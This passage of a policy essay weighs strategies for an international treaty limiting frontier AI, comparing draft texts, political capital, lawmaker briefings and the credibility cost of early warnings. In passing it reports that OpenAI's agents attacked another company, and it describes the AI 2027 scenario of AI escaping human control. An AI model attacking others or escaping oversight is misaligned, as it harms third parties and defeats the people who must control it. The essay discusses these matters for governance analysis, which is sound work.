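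A draft can also reveal a disagreement nobody had noticed. Most proposals to limit AI explain how the limits would start but say little about how they would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines eight international regimes, including the Washington Naval Treaty, the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the Paris climate agreement. None sets specific conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. Most of their exit clauses cover states that want to leave early.

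He then graded seven possible conditions for relaxing a limit on computing power, including a fixed expiry date, a period without AI accidents, and progress in safety research. He judged each on whether it tracks the real danger, whether everyone can verify it, how much freedom it leaves to governments, and whether it has a precedent. Everyone can see when a fixed date has passed, but that is no evidence of safety. Progress in safety research is the most accurate guide, but experts disagree on how to measure it.

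Finke recommends that governments impose the limits first and spend the next few years deciding how to lift them. His version differs from MIRI's in several ways:

| | MIRI | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited, with a review conference every three years | Five years, which the parties may extend by two |
| Who decides when to relax the limits | The council, by consensus | All parties, on conditions that a new body proposes |
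| Notice a state must give to leave | 12 months, during which it gives up its large chip clusters | 4 months |

Finke's withdrawal clause lets members leave within four months, because the fastest builder of a data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement got enough chips for a frontier training run and started building, members would need to be able to leave within that time to stay ahead. MIRI wants leaving to be slow and difficult, because one departure could restart the race. A government that feared being trapped would prefer Finke's clause, while one that feared cheating by others would prefer MIRI's. Diplomats would have faced this problem eventually, but they can now start with two worked-out positions.

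Under Finke's design, if the parties cannot agree on the conditions after five years, they must either agree to an extension or let the agreement end. This is a weakness, because a state that wants the agreement to end can refuse to agree to anything. Finke mentions one remedy, letting a chosen group of states decide for everyone, but smaller states would probably resist that.

### Campaigning and quiet drafting

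Kingdon found that presidents, prominent members of Congress and journalists have the most influence on which problems get attention, while academics, career officials and legislative staff mostly supply the options. A treaty campaign therefore has two separate tasks, drawing attention to the problem and developing options, and public campaigning suits the first much better than the second.

Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, from June 2026, belongs to the first kind. It is an essay for general readers and warns that time to act is running out. Finke's paper, which he presented at a workshop on technical AI governance, belongs to the second. Both are public, but a hostile senator is much more likely to come across the essay.

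If a prepared text improves the chance of agreement, advocates can get much of that benefit by drafting quietly, which uses up little influence and gives opponents little to attack. The comparison in the first section should therefore weigh the harm done by campaigning against only the additional benefit it brings. Quiet drafting has a drawback, though, because specialists cannot get used to a text they have not seen, and Finke could hardly have built on MIRI's agreement if MIRI had kept it private.

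Lawyers are likely to do much of the drafting. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that technology executives' warnings make international legal work on AI urgent. Koh was once the State Department's legal adviser, so he knows how a government clears a treaty text. MIRI's researchers have less of this experience. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the web version of their text, they say they are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law.

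But early drafting may be less necessary than its supporters think. In *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky*, a German-language interview in Sonntagsblatt, the international lawyer Silja Vöneky says that lawyers can turn an agreed goal into fairly watertight rules. She gives the example of the Antarctic Treaty, whose members agreed to keep the continent peaceful and accept unannounced inspections of their research stations. In her view, AI regulation lacks political and social will. If she is right, a draft saves governments some weeks or months of work. That could decide the outcome if governments are willing to act for only three months, but would hardly matter if they stay willing for three years.

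Governments can have a usable draft and still not agree, as happened with autonomous weapons. The UN has discussed these weapons since 2013, and Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* describes a recent setback to efforts to negotiate a binding treaty. In May 2023 the United States and six other countries offered the negotiators in Geneva draft articles compiled largely from conclusions the whole group had already accepted, but the group did not adopt them.

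### Narrow agreements after a shock

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht accepts that preparation matters but thinks most people are preparing the wrong thing. He doubts that governments will ever agree on a broad system to prevent harm from AI. The United States wants little from other countries on AI regulation because it can regulate its own companies. The United States and China both guard their best models, and verification would give outsiders access to them. Other governments lack the leverage to force either country to agree. Governments also disagree about how important AI is, and each will change its mind several times during a long negotiation.

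He therefore expects several narrow agreements, each in response to an event. One of his examples is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Britain, the United States and Japan kept building warships after the First World War until Britain could no longer afford the race and the Americans had little need for more ships. He thinks the best guide may be the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a narrow agreement that dealt with one danger from one country and that China and Russia also supported. A similar agreement on AI might follow a cyberattack or an engineered disease that frightened several governments at once.

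Leicht imagines leaders meeting at two in the morning with hastily assembled advisers and no time to design an institution. He wants specialists to keep short proposals "in the drawer" for such moments, written in the language of the officials who will use them. The proposals should also be modular, so that leaders can take one useful part without accepting the rest.

A leader could adopt the easier early steps in the MIRI draft, such as the hotline or the tracking of chip sales, without the rest. MIRI expects governments to spread the draft's provisions over several treaties, as they did with nuclear weapons, but the main provisions depend on one another. A limit on computing power weakens every year if research on training methods continues, and nobody can enforce it without knowing where the chips are.

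A framework convention is easier to adopt in stages. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a 2024 proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others, would have governments quickly adopt shared principles and then add protocols, or separate supplementary agreements, on the most urgent problems. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, recommends the same structure for the AI cooperation organisation that China has proposed, because obligations could then grow as consensus does. Governments could adopt the convention before a crisis and the protocols after it. Leicht would probably answer that even a convention needs American support, which is missing.

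Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, call for an international AI agency now. Their title is an objection to Leicht, but he claims that governments will wait whatever anybody recommends, not that waiting is desirable. Evidence that governments ought to act sooner does not refute this claim, but a binding agreement before any major disaster would.

Other treaty advocates think early drafters worry too much about details. Trade negotiators start with the shared aim of more trade and a few industries each side wants to protect. They learn where the other side will not give way only by negotiating. On this view, it is premature to say China or the United States would never accept a limit on AI, because nobody has offered either of them anything in return. These advocates think a clear common goal is essential. Members of the World Health Organization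 began work on a pandemic agreement in 2021 without one, and the text they adopted in 2025 leaves each government in charge of its own health policy. By contrast, governments that wanted to avoid nuclear war negotiated a series of partial treaties, even though the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy had failed.

This argument is strongest on red lines, the demands a government will not accept. Some are already public, such as the American rejection of centralised global control. Others depend on what else is being negotiated. Leicht observes that most of what Washington wants from other countries, such as manufacturing or military bases, has nothing to do with AI. A draft that deals only with AI leaves out the trades that might persuade the United States to sign.

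The argument is weaker if the negotiations have to be quick. The Indian Express article *AI global governance needs China to sign on* describes the UN's talks on cyberattacks, in which a group of government experts first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms. If governments took that long to discover their red lines on AI, they would be setting limits for systems that had long since been replaced. A draft cannot reveal the red lines, but it may let negotiators reach the real disagreements in the first week.

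### When the technology outruns the text

A numerical limit in a draft treaty starts to become outdated as soon as it is written. MIRI's researchers use an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took four times as much computing power as MIRI's upper limit allows. If that estimate is right, a developer could match it within the limit about 15 months later, in spring 2026.

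To keep out the same capabilities as in November 2025, governments would have to lower the limit from 10^24 to about 10^23 FLOP within two years. In a little over four years, they would have to lower it to 10^22, the level below which MIRI currently requires no approval. The limit on unmonitored chips would also have to fall, from 16 to fewer than two within two years. MIRI warns that if this continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous and might be impossible to monitor.

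MIRI's restrictions on research are meant to stop this decline, but they would begin only when the agreement takes effect. If governments adopted the 2025 text in late 2029 without changing the numbers, a training run at the limit would be as effective as one with about 80 times the computing power when MIRI chose the limit. This estimate is an average from past trends, and a single invention could weaken the limit further. MIRI cites research which found that one design, the transformer, was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A limit on training also would not stop developers from improving a system by giving it more computing power when it answers questions.

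The drafters foresaw much of this. MIRI's draft treaty would have a technical body test new models and revise the thresholds, although either superpower could veto a change. MIRI says its numbers are guesses, included to make the text feel concrete. A real treaty might put the numbers in an annex, which governments can usually change more easily than the main text. The procedures for inspections and disputes will probably stay usable much longer than the numbers, so future negotiators are most likely to reuse those parts.

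Political leaders can also rework an early text once its subject gains political attention. Leicht gives the example of the EU's AI Act, which began as technical legislation on what was then a minor subject. When AI became prominent, ministers and heads of government took over from the specialists. They saw the law as economic policy and distrusted compromises that officials had made with consumer protection in mind. They revised its structure, and in Leicht's account the law almost failed.

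The same history also supports early drafting. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and the proposal had no dedicated rules for general-purpose AI models. Legislators could add such rules to the existing bill, which became law in 2024. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and the Commission can adjust that threshold. The old text caused trouble, but starting from nothing in 2023 would probably have taken longer.

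### When only half of the proposal passes

The other danger is that politicians will adopt only the part of the proposal that suits them. Leicht thinks that if the pause movement succeeds, the most likely result is a domestic halt without a treaty, which he considers worse than no halt. His example is the bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez to halt data centre construction.

He argues that a halt could pass only if opponents of AI who worry about jobs, the environment, the power of technology companies and human extinction all supported it. These groups have cooperated to stop Congress from overriding state AI laws, but blocking a law requires much less agreement than writing one. He expects groups with larger constituencies to outweigh the people who fear extinction when the details are settled. Congress might then halt construction without banning chip exports, or make AI products harder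 to release while companies go on developing more powerful systems internally.

The election calendar also favours the domestic half, since sponsors would want a result before the presidential primaries. The bill relies on chip export controls to cover the international side. He objects that the chip industry can gradually move to other countries, and that companies could bring together chips already abroad.

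Both sides give similar estimates of the American lead. MIRI's researchers estimate that an American pause alone might buy six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and Finke puts the lead at about seven months. The two sides disagree about what happens afterwards. Leicht thinks the present situation is unusually favourable, because several private companies lead the field and democracies control most of the supply chain, and that a failed pause would lose this advantage. MIRI expects superintelligence to be catastrophic whoever builds it, so it cares less about who leads. It sees a pause by one country as mostly a small delay, which becomes harmful if it makes a treaty harder to reach. How people judge such a pause therefore depends on how likely they think it is that companies can make superintelligence safe.

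The local votes of 3 November 2026 give some evidence about the coalition. Voters in ten states voted on 41 data centre measures and favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. The Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard approved outright bans with 76 and 77 per cent of the vote. A Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

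The reported motives fit Leicht's prediction that fear of catastrophe would drop out as a motive. In Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), a Florida organiser says people kept bringing up their utility bills. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, local control and the speed of expansion. But these decisions were about local land use, so voters had no reason to bring up extinction. The same people might give different reasons for supporting a national law.

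The measures also do very little of what a treaty would do. Many apply only to data centres above 25 megawatts, and some last only 180 days. Including cooling and other equipment, 25 megawatts can run roughly 18,000 H100 chips, which by a rough calculation could complete a training run at MIRI's upper limit in less than a day. Developers can also build in the next county. The National Law Review reports that existing data centres may become more valuable because new competitors will find it harder to open. So far, the votes have moved AI development elsewhere more than they have slowed it, and they are too weak to test Leicht's fear that a national halt would drive the industry abroad.

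One reply from pause advocates, which Leicht himself reports, is that today's bills are groundwork. Their supporters do not expect them to pass in the current Congress, but want a version ready for the aftermath of a serious near miss, when much more might be possible. This is what Kingdon calls softening up. The argument is reasonable, but it does not explain why the groundwork should be a data-centre moratorium rather than a treaty or a verification law.

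MIRI also sees the mixed coalition as an advantage. Its researchers argue that a halt would reduce unemployment, misuse and conflict between states, so people who don't fear extinction may still support one. Their support could supply the votes, but it doesn't ensure that they will insist on chip inspections in China once construction in Ohio has stopped.

A domestic restriction might even help a treaty, because companies that already face limits at home have a reason to want the same limits on foreign competitors. The United States banned most aerosols containing ozone-depleting chemicals in 1978 and later pressed other countries for the Montreal Protocol. But the American ban helped the ozone layer before other countries acted. If Leicht is right about where the chips and researchers would go, a unilateral pause on AI would not bring a similar benefit.

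Careful drafting could reduce the danger. A bill could state that a halt begins only when China and other named countries have accepted equivalent limits, and could fund inspectors and chip tracking in the meantime. Legislators could still delete the condition, and might be tempted to in an election year, but they would have to do it openly, and the people who wrote the condition could explain the consequences of removing it.

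## What political capital is and how an early push spends it

A bill that delays an American AI halt until China joins needs sponsors who will defend that condition in an election year, using time and goodwill that could have gone to another bill. People call such resources political capital, but they aren't like money in a single bank account, because they belong to different people and don't all shrink with use.

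| Resource | Who controls it | Effect of using it | How it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative time | The chamber and its leaders | The hours are gone | Each session brings about as many new hours as the last |
| Favours | The person or government to whom others owe them | Calling one in uses it up | By helping others again |
| Access to officials | The official, who decides whom to meet | A good meeting can lead to more, and a bad one can end the contact | Slowly, and from the beginning when the official leaves |
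| Coalition partners | The partners themselves | A bold demand drives some away and attracts others | Through shared work, if the partners still trust each other |
| Money and staff | Donors and organisations | The money and hours are gone | Through new donations, which publicity may attract |

Legislative time and favours are the forms of political capital most like money, while access can grow with use. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes how she built contacts in the British Parliament for ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence. At the end of each meeting, she tries to ask which colleague might also be interested. She also wrote repeatedly to people who had not replied, and reports that nobody was angry and some thanked her.

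The more access an advocate has, the more it can lose through an early push. lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, counts at least 530 meetings on AI between British ministers and industry from late 2024 to late 2025, and about one between ministers and ControlAI. A group in that position has little access to lose by annoying ministers, and much less than one that meets them every month.

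Political capital can also disappear without being used. The Conservative Environment Network, which organises Conservative MPs around environmental policy, had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election, according to lgonza. An advocate who lost a fifth of her contacts each year to elections and job changes would have about a third of them left if she saved them for a policy window five years away. Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* credits repeated meetings between safety advocates and Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, with two of the movement's main early successes, Britain's AI safety institute and the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Sunak lost office in 2024 but the institute still exists, so using that access while it lasted was probably the right decision.

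Some campaigners go further and argue that a public fight creates capital. Friends of the Earth began its Big Ask campaign in 2005 for a law that would bind Britain to cut its emissions, when no country had passed such a law. By lgonza's account, about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion, and the Climate Change Act became law in 2008. Support for this ambitious demand grew during the campaign. But unlike ControlAI, Friends of the Earth had well over a hundred staff, and most politicians already accepted that the problem it was campaigning on, climate change, was real.

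The head of the French think tank CeSIA makes a similar case about AI in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. He objects to plans that treat political will as fixed and focus only on how to use it. He estimates that a majority of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. People rarely change their minds after one conversation, so he wants several groups to repeat the same warning independently. On this view, a second group with the same message adds to the first group's influence. He acknowledges that he has an interest, since his think tank does this kind of work.

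His argument applies better to access and public attention than to money and staff. He estimates that American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. If he is right that advocacy is scarcer, moving a researcher into it may be worthwhile, but that researcher's work still goes undone.

### What the Senate's time costs a treaty

The best statistical evidence that treaties compete for limited resources comes from the United States. *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* (Kelley and Pevehouse, 2015) examines why the country often helps to create treaties and then never joins them. Sometimes the treaty lacks the votes, but the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has stalled since 1994 even though every president in the following two decades listed it as a priority and more than two-thirds of the Senate supported it at times.

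Their explanation is opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of a resource. The president's staff must analyse the treaty and write to the Senate about it, and then the Foreign Relations Committee must consider it before the full Senate debates it. A handful of opponents can prolong that debate even when they have no chance of defeating the treaty. Senate leaders know this and schedule other business instead. Even supporters of a treaty may delay it. As a senator, Barack Obama joined a letter urging President Bush to send the tobacco control treaty to the Senate, but six years into his own presidency he had not sent it.

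A president whose party holds many seats can pass more domestic laws, so each hour he spends on a treaty means giving up more domestic legislation. This leads to the surprising prediction that he will advance treaties more slowly when his party holds more seats.

Kelley and Pevehouse tested this on 352 multilateral treaties that the United States had signed, leaving out agreements that presidents can make without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Presidents sent 320 of the treaties to the Senate, after 1.8 years on average, and the Senate took about two more years. Roughly a quarter never got through. The researchers used survival models, which estimate how different conditions lengthen or shorten a wait.

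The results support the prediction. When the president's party held 50 per cent of the seats in Congress instead of 35 per cent, the predicted median wait before he sent a treaty to the Senate was almost three years longer. Presidents with higher approval ratings also waited longer. In the Senate, treaties moved about 40 per cent more slowly outside presidential election years, when it is easier to pass domestic laws. Treaties that needed a further law to put them into effect took about 40 per cent longer.

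The size of these delays is less certain than their direction. The predictions in years are for human rights treaties, the slowest kind, so most treaties would be delayed less. In a simpler comparison, presidents sent the Senate about 16 per cent of waiting treaties a year when their party had a majority and 20 per cent when it did not. That difference narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. There was also no sign that presidents hurry treaties through at the end of their terms to secure a legacy.

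The study does not show that an early push spends capital. It covers only treaties that a president had already signed, and an unsigned draft AI treaty takes up no time on the Senate floor. The study is more relevant to what would happen after advocates got a treaty signed. An agreement limiting AI chips would almost certainly need a further law, and even a sympathetic president with a large majority might put his domestic plans first. Steps a president can take alone, such as setting up a hotline, would avoid most of this problem.

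The same research also contains an argument for public campaigning. A State Department official told Kelley that "treaties don't have a constituency". About 70 per cent of Americans supported the International Criminal Court in 2012, but senators who opposed it knew that the issue would not decide their elections. An early push might help to build a constituency for an AI treaty. ControlAI has helped Americans send more than 195,000 messages asking their representatives to support a ban on superintelligence, though the example of the court is a reason for caution about whether any of the senders would change their vote over it.

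### A demand that opponents can quote

Some people defend calling for an AI pause as an opening bid, made in the hope of settling for less. A seller who opens with a high price risks little, because the buyer can only refuse or make a lower offer. A politician who opens by demanding a pause risks more, because opponents can also tell everyone else about the demand.

Suppose an advocate says publicly that she wants a pause but is willing to negotiate. A year later she testifies for a law that would make companies report safety incidents. A hostile senator can ignore incident reporting and ask whether she still wants to give up America's lead over China, or whether she would bomb data centres, which the MIRI draft allows as a last resort. She can answer that the pause would bind China too, but explaining that takes longer than making the accusation. He would have had much less to attack her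 with if she had only ever asked for reporting.

Leicht thinks such records last. After Vice President Vance disavowed AI safety at the Paris summit in early 2025, many advocates hoped to regain influence by calling their subject AI security instead. Leicht expected this to fail because a politician's aides can find out with one search which side someone took on SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. He also argues that a measure that demands little can pass quietly with votes from both parties, whereas one that demands a lot gives either party a reason to attack it publicly. He advised the movement to protect its political capital "at almost all costs", even by distancing itself from state AI laws.

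But opponents do not need a radical quotation to defeat a bill. They defeated SB 1047, which Soares describes as mild. So the damage from an opening bid is only what it adds to the attacks a mild proposal would have met anyway. That may be small if the industry fights every rule equally hard. It is probably larger with undecided legislators, who have no settled view of the advocate and may rely on whatever their aides find first.

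Advocates who save political capital also have to decide when to spend it. Leicht warned that the first serious AI accident might be a catastrophe, so he did not recommend waiting for an accident. Advocates who follow his advice have to decide which measure is important enough to spend capital on, and those who think only a treaty would help may conclude that there is nothing else to save it for.

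### Working for cheap measures

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the nonprofit Redwood Research, describes his moderate approach in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*. He says he spends most of his time on risk-reducing measures that would burden AI companies relatively little, and on persuading the companies to do slightly more. He calls people who demand burdensome restrictions, such as MIRI's staff, radicals, though he does not necessarily disagree with them. He attributes the difference in approach partly to specialisation, since he enjoys arguing about details with sceptical experts, and partly to real disagreements about the risks.

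He mainly argues that each kind of work affects how a person thinks. AI company staff know the subject well, so they notice when he bluffs and sometimes change his mind. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know less and whose attention they have to win. He finds that many radicals become careless with their arguments as a result.

Shlegeris is also describing a particular kind of capital, his standing with a few well-informed people. He builds it by being right about details they can check. He can tell them alarming things privately without worrying how a stranger would interpret his words, and he can make specific requests and see whether anyone acts on them. He thinks radicals are more easily misled by people who only claim to agree with them.

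Shlegeris accepts that this kind of access can make moderates too friendly to the companies they advise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, went further in the comments, arguing that moderate circles select people for holding agreeable opinions. His example was a 2021 forecast that put human-level AI around 2050. Another commenter replied that a person can hold extreme beliefs and still use moderate methods, which seems to be Shlegeris's position.

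A moderate is also limited by what the companies are willing to do. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* quotes Shlegeris saying that about 40 measures, none of them especially hard, would probably remove much of the danger of AI systems working against their developers. He has become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies will find time for. Good relations with company staff may get a few more of these measures adopted but are unlikely to produce an international agreement.

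### The case for saying what one fears

In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares argues that caution also uses up trust, and not only when a demand looks too modest for the danger. He considers the advice to talk about lost jobs or AI-assisted terrorism instead of extinction. He writes that an advocate who privately considers these issues secondary will argue for them slightly unconvincingly, and that listeners will then be less inclined to treat her as an ally or a source of information. If he is right, the milder message reduces the access it was meant to protect.

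Soares's evidence is mostly personal. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* describes a dinner at which he encouraged the other guests to tell an elected official what worried them. The boldest suggestion was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about AI improving itself and wiping out humanity, perhaps beginning within three years.

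Soares also reports how people responded to advance copies of his book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified endorsement and one said he had no time. Soares admits these responses come from a selected group. Famous strangers seldom replied to his emails, and most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress had praised the book to him in private, but when he wrote, none of them would do so in public.

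The private praise can support either side. Soares takes it as a sign that officials are ready for the conversation. But a politician who agrees in private and stays silent in public probably expects that speaking out would hurt her politically. The advocate may have lost nothing by being candid, but a treaty needs the politician's capital, which she is still saving.

Soares recommends bold content, but he accepts that an arrogant manner can annoy people and cause backlash. He and Yudkowsky also say they have no expertise in politics.

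A case from CeSIA shows what a coalition can lose through caution. About ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed a call for international red lines on AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. They named no specific risk because they feared that officials who disagreed about one would stop reading. CeSIA's head hesitated for two weeks, asked the others to name the risks, and then sent a separate submission that did. CeSIA lost the added influence of a joint submission, and the coalition stayed united by leaving out what most worried its members.

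### What ControlAI's briefings show

ControlAI has tested something close to Soares's advice on a larger scale. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians, usually with a colleague. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. She estimated that 80 to 85 per cent were only somewhat familiar with AI.

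She began by showing lawmakers the 2023 statement in which Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. She let them read the names because she thought a campaigner lacked the authority to convince anyone of that risk. She then asked them to publicly support ControlAI's campaign, which meant acknowledging the extinction risk and calling for regulation of the most advanced systems. One in three did, although people had told ControlAI beforehand that lawmakers would never support such strong wording.

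By 5 May 2026 the campaign had grown to 125 signatories, 93 of them in the Westminster Parliament, after more than 160 meetings, according to lgonza. About 48.5 per cent of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. By March 2026 ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026).

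The rise from one in three to almost one in two fits the idea that political capital grows with use, since an MP may sign more readily after seeing colleagues do so. It could also have come from better presentations by the team or more worrying news about AI.

All these figures come from people who want ControlAI to succeed. García Martínez was on its staff. The assessment lgonza co-wrote comes from Torchbearer Community, a group ControlAI staff helped found, and recommends that donors give ControlAI more money. The writers declare this conflict of interest and published their comparisons to invite criticism.

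Politicians also chose whether to accept a briefing, and one who gives 45 minutes to an unknown group is probably more open to its message than one who ignores the email. The 93 signatories at Westminster were split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 were MPs, or 7 per cent of the House of Commons. If ControlAI briefed every MP, between 7 and 48.5 per cent would probably sign. Only the upper part of that range comes near the majority needed to pass a law.

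A signature also commits a politician to little. García Martínez warns that parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting wasted their time, so she sensibly looks for actions such as signing, making introductions or sponsoring an event. Signing is still one of the easier of these. As it stood in 2026, the statement attributes the concern about extinction to scientists and company heads. It warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation, but it does not mention a treaty or a ban.

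Fewer MPs gave their support when ControlAI's allies needed more than a signed statement. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, helped draft an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, at most about a quarter of those who had signed ControlAI's statement. Sponsors rarely ask every sympathetic colleague to join them, so actual support may have been higher. A harder test would be a vote against party instructions, like the one in October 2011, when 81 Conservative MPs defied their party to vote for a referendum on EU membership.

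The demand became bolder in September 2026, when Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pursue an international agreement against it. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban, but the government answered that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). If nearly all of these MPs and peers were among the 93 who had signed ControlAI's statement by May, about three-quarters of those signatories accepted a much larger demand; if only half were, about 40 per cent did. A high share would be good evidence that the first request led to the second. But OpenAI's agents had attacked another company in July, which may have persuaded some supporters of the ban. Either way, backbench support had not changed the government's position.

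In the United States, ControlAI makes the bolder request from the start, and it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff on the need for a global ban. Its page about this work lists the number of briefings and messages but not the number of lawmakers who took a public position. The British record is therefore weak evidence of how American legislators respond to a treaty demand.

### Whether groups can hold separate stocks

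If each group has its own political capital, a radical group can spend its own without harming moderates. The American experiments on peaceful groups with radical demands found no loss of support for the moderate group beside them. ControlAI tries to keep its position distinct. It does not support data-centre moratoriums, and in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, its founder, Miotti, contrasts the ban he wants with the slower "pacing" that the heads of AI companies have called for.

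Opponents have reasons to ignore such distinctions. ControlAI drafted the British bill and advised on Sanders's bill, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, a Turkish news report. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, uses this connection against Sanders. It repeats a claim that ControlAI wrote his bill in London, though a quotation in the same article describes the group only as a consultant on the bill. It also names Jaan Tallinn, an investor in the AI company Anthropic, as ControlAI's funder. The article thus makes Sanders answerable for both a British campaign and an AI company's investor.

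How well groups can keep their reputations separate probably depends on what their audience knows. Staff at an AI company can tell Redwood from MIRI, so Redwood's Shlegeris loses little credibility with them when MIRI publishes a draft treaty. Most British parliamentarians were only slightly familiar with AI, and MPs typically have three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents. An office like that may remember only that some people are alarmed about AI. A moderate who depends on Congress or Parliament therefore risks losing more credibility when other groups push for a treaty than one who works with companies.

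Donors can link groups too. If one donor supports both a campaign for a ban and the lawyers drafting a reporting law, the two compete for the same grant even when their arguments don't conflict. A campaign that finds new donors avoids this problem, and may help other groups if those donors later widen their giving.

Legislative time is the hardest resource to divide. Sanders's ban, Sherman's research bill and the AI Kill Switch Act all need hearings and votes from the same Congress. Members of both parties introduced the Kill Switch Act in July 2026, and it would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. If the ban makes a few senators determined to obstruct anything about AI, the Kill Switch Act's sponsors will need more hours to pass it, even if they have had no contact with ControlAI.

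## Whether early warnings cost advocates their credibility

Early warnings can use up an advocate's credibility, which is a form of political capital. To ask for a treaty, she has to describe a danger alarming enough to justify it, and her listeners form some idea of when it will arrive. If it doesn't arrive by then, they may ignore her next warning, even if it is better founded. Leicht (2024) describes this "boy-who-cried-wolf" effect in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, an article for Tech Policy Press. He writes that policy organisations usually take care to explain that a given disaster is unlikely but worth preventing. Officials who hear about it in short meetings or from the press remember only the disaster.

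### Failed predictions and misheard warnings

A prediction that something will happen by a certain date is wrong if the date passes and nothing happens, but a few uneventful years are little evidence against a conditional warning, which says that something might happen, or will happen unless somebody acts. Most calls for an AI treaty, including MIRI's, are conditional, but listeners remember dates better than conditions. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes how AI might escape human control within a few years. Its writers said that their estimates were somewhat later than 2027, but if nothing like this has happened by 2028, a legislator who knows only the title will probably decide that they were wrong.

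An advocate can lose most of her credibility over a claim she never made if a legislator mishears her warning, even if the legislator's reasoning is sound. Suppose a legislator thinks an advocate is as likely to be right about AI as wrong. If the advocate is right, there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster within five years, and if she is wrong, there is none. After five years without a disaster, the legislator's confidence in her should fall from 50 per cent to 47 per cent. But if the legislator heard the warning as a 90 per cent chance, that confidence should fall to 9 per cent.

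Even an effective warning can look false afterward. Programmers spent years correcting software that could not handle the year 2000, and when little went wrong in January 2000, many people concluded that the alarm had been exaggerated. If companies add safeguards because of a warning and no disaster follows, advocates cannot easily prove that the safeguards prevented one.

### What researchers have found about false alarms

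About three in four tornado warnings from the US National Weather Service are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) analysed American tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 and found that, after allowing for other factors, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and injuries by 14 to 32 per cent.

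False alarms and longer notice had effects of about equal size. Simmons and Sutter inferred that the Weather Service could not save lives by warning more readily and accepting more false alarms, or by warning less readily to reduce them. The data cover casualties rather than how people responded to warnings, so some unmeasured difference between the areas may explain part of the result.

An experiment can rule out such differences. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked students to manage a town's winter roads over 60 simulated nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000. A computer advised most participants when to salt. For some it recommended salting whenever the chance of a freeze reached 10 per cent, and for others only at 20, 30 or 40 per cent. The table gives results from LeClerc (2014),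 *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, for the students who received advice, out of 354 in total. Missed freezes are calculated from his figures.

| Chance of a freeze at which the computer advised salting | Recommendations that were false alarms | Freezes missed, out of 18 | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
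| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The compliance score compares participants' choices with those of people who had no advice, so a score of 1.00 means the advice made no difference. Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, but compliance was lowest among participants whose computer gave the fewest false alarms and missed the most freezes.

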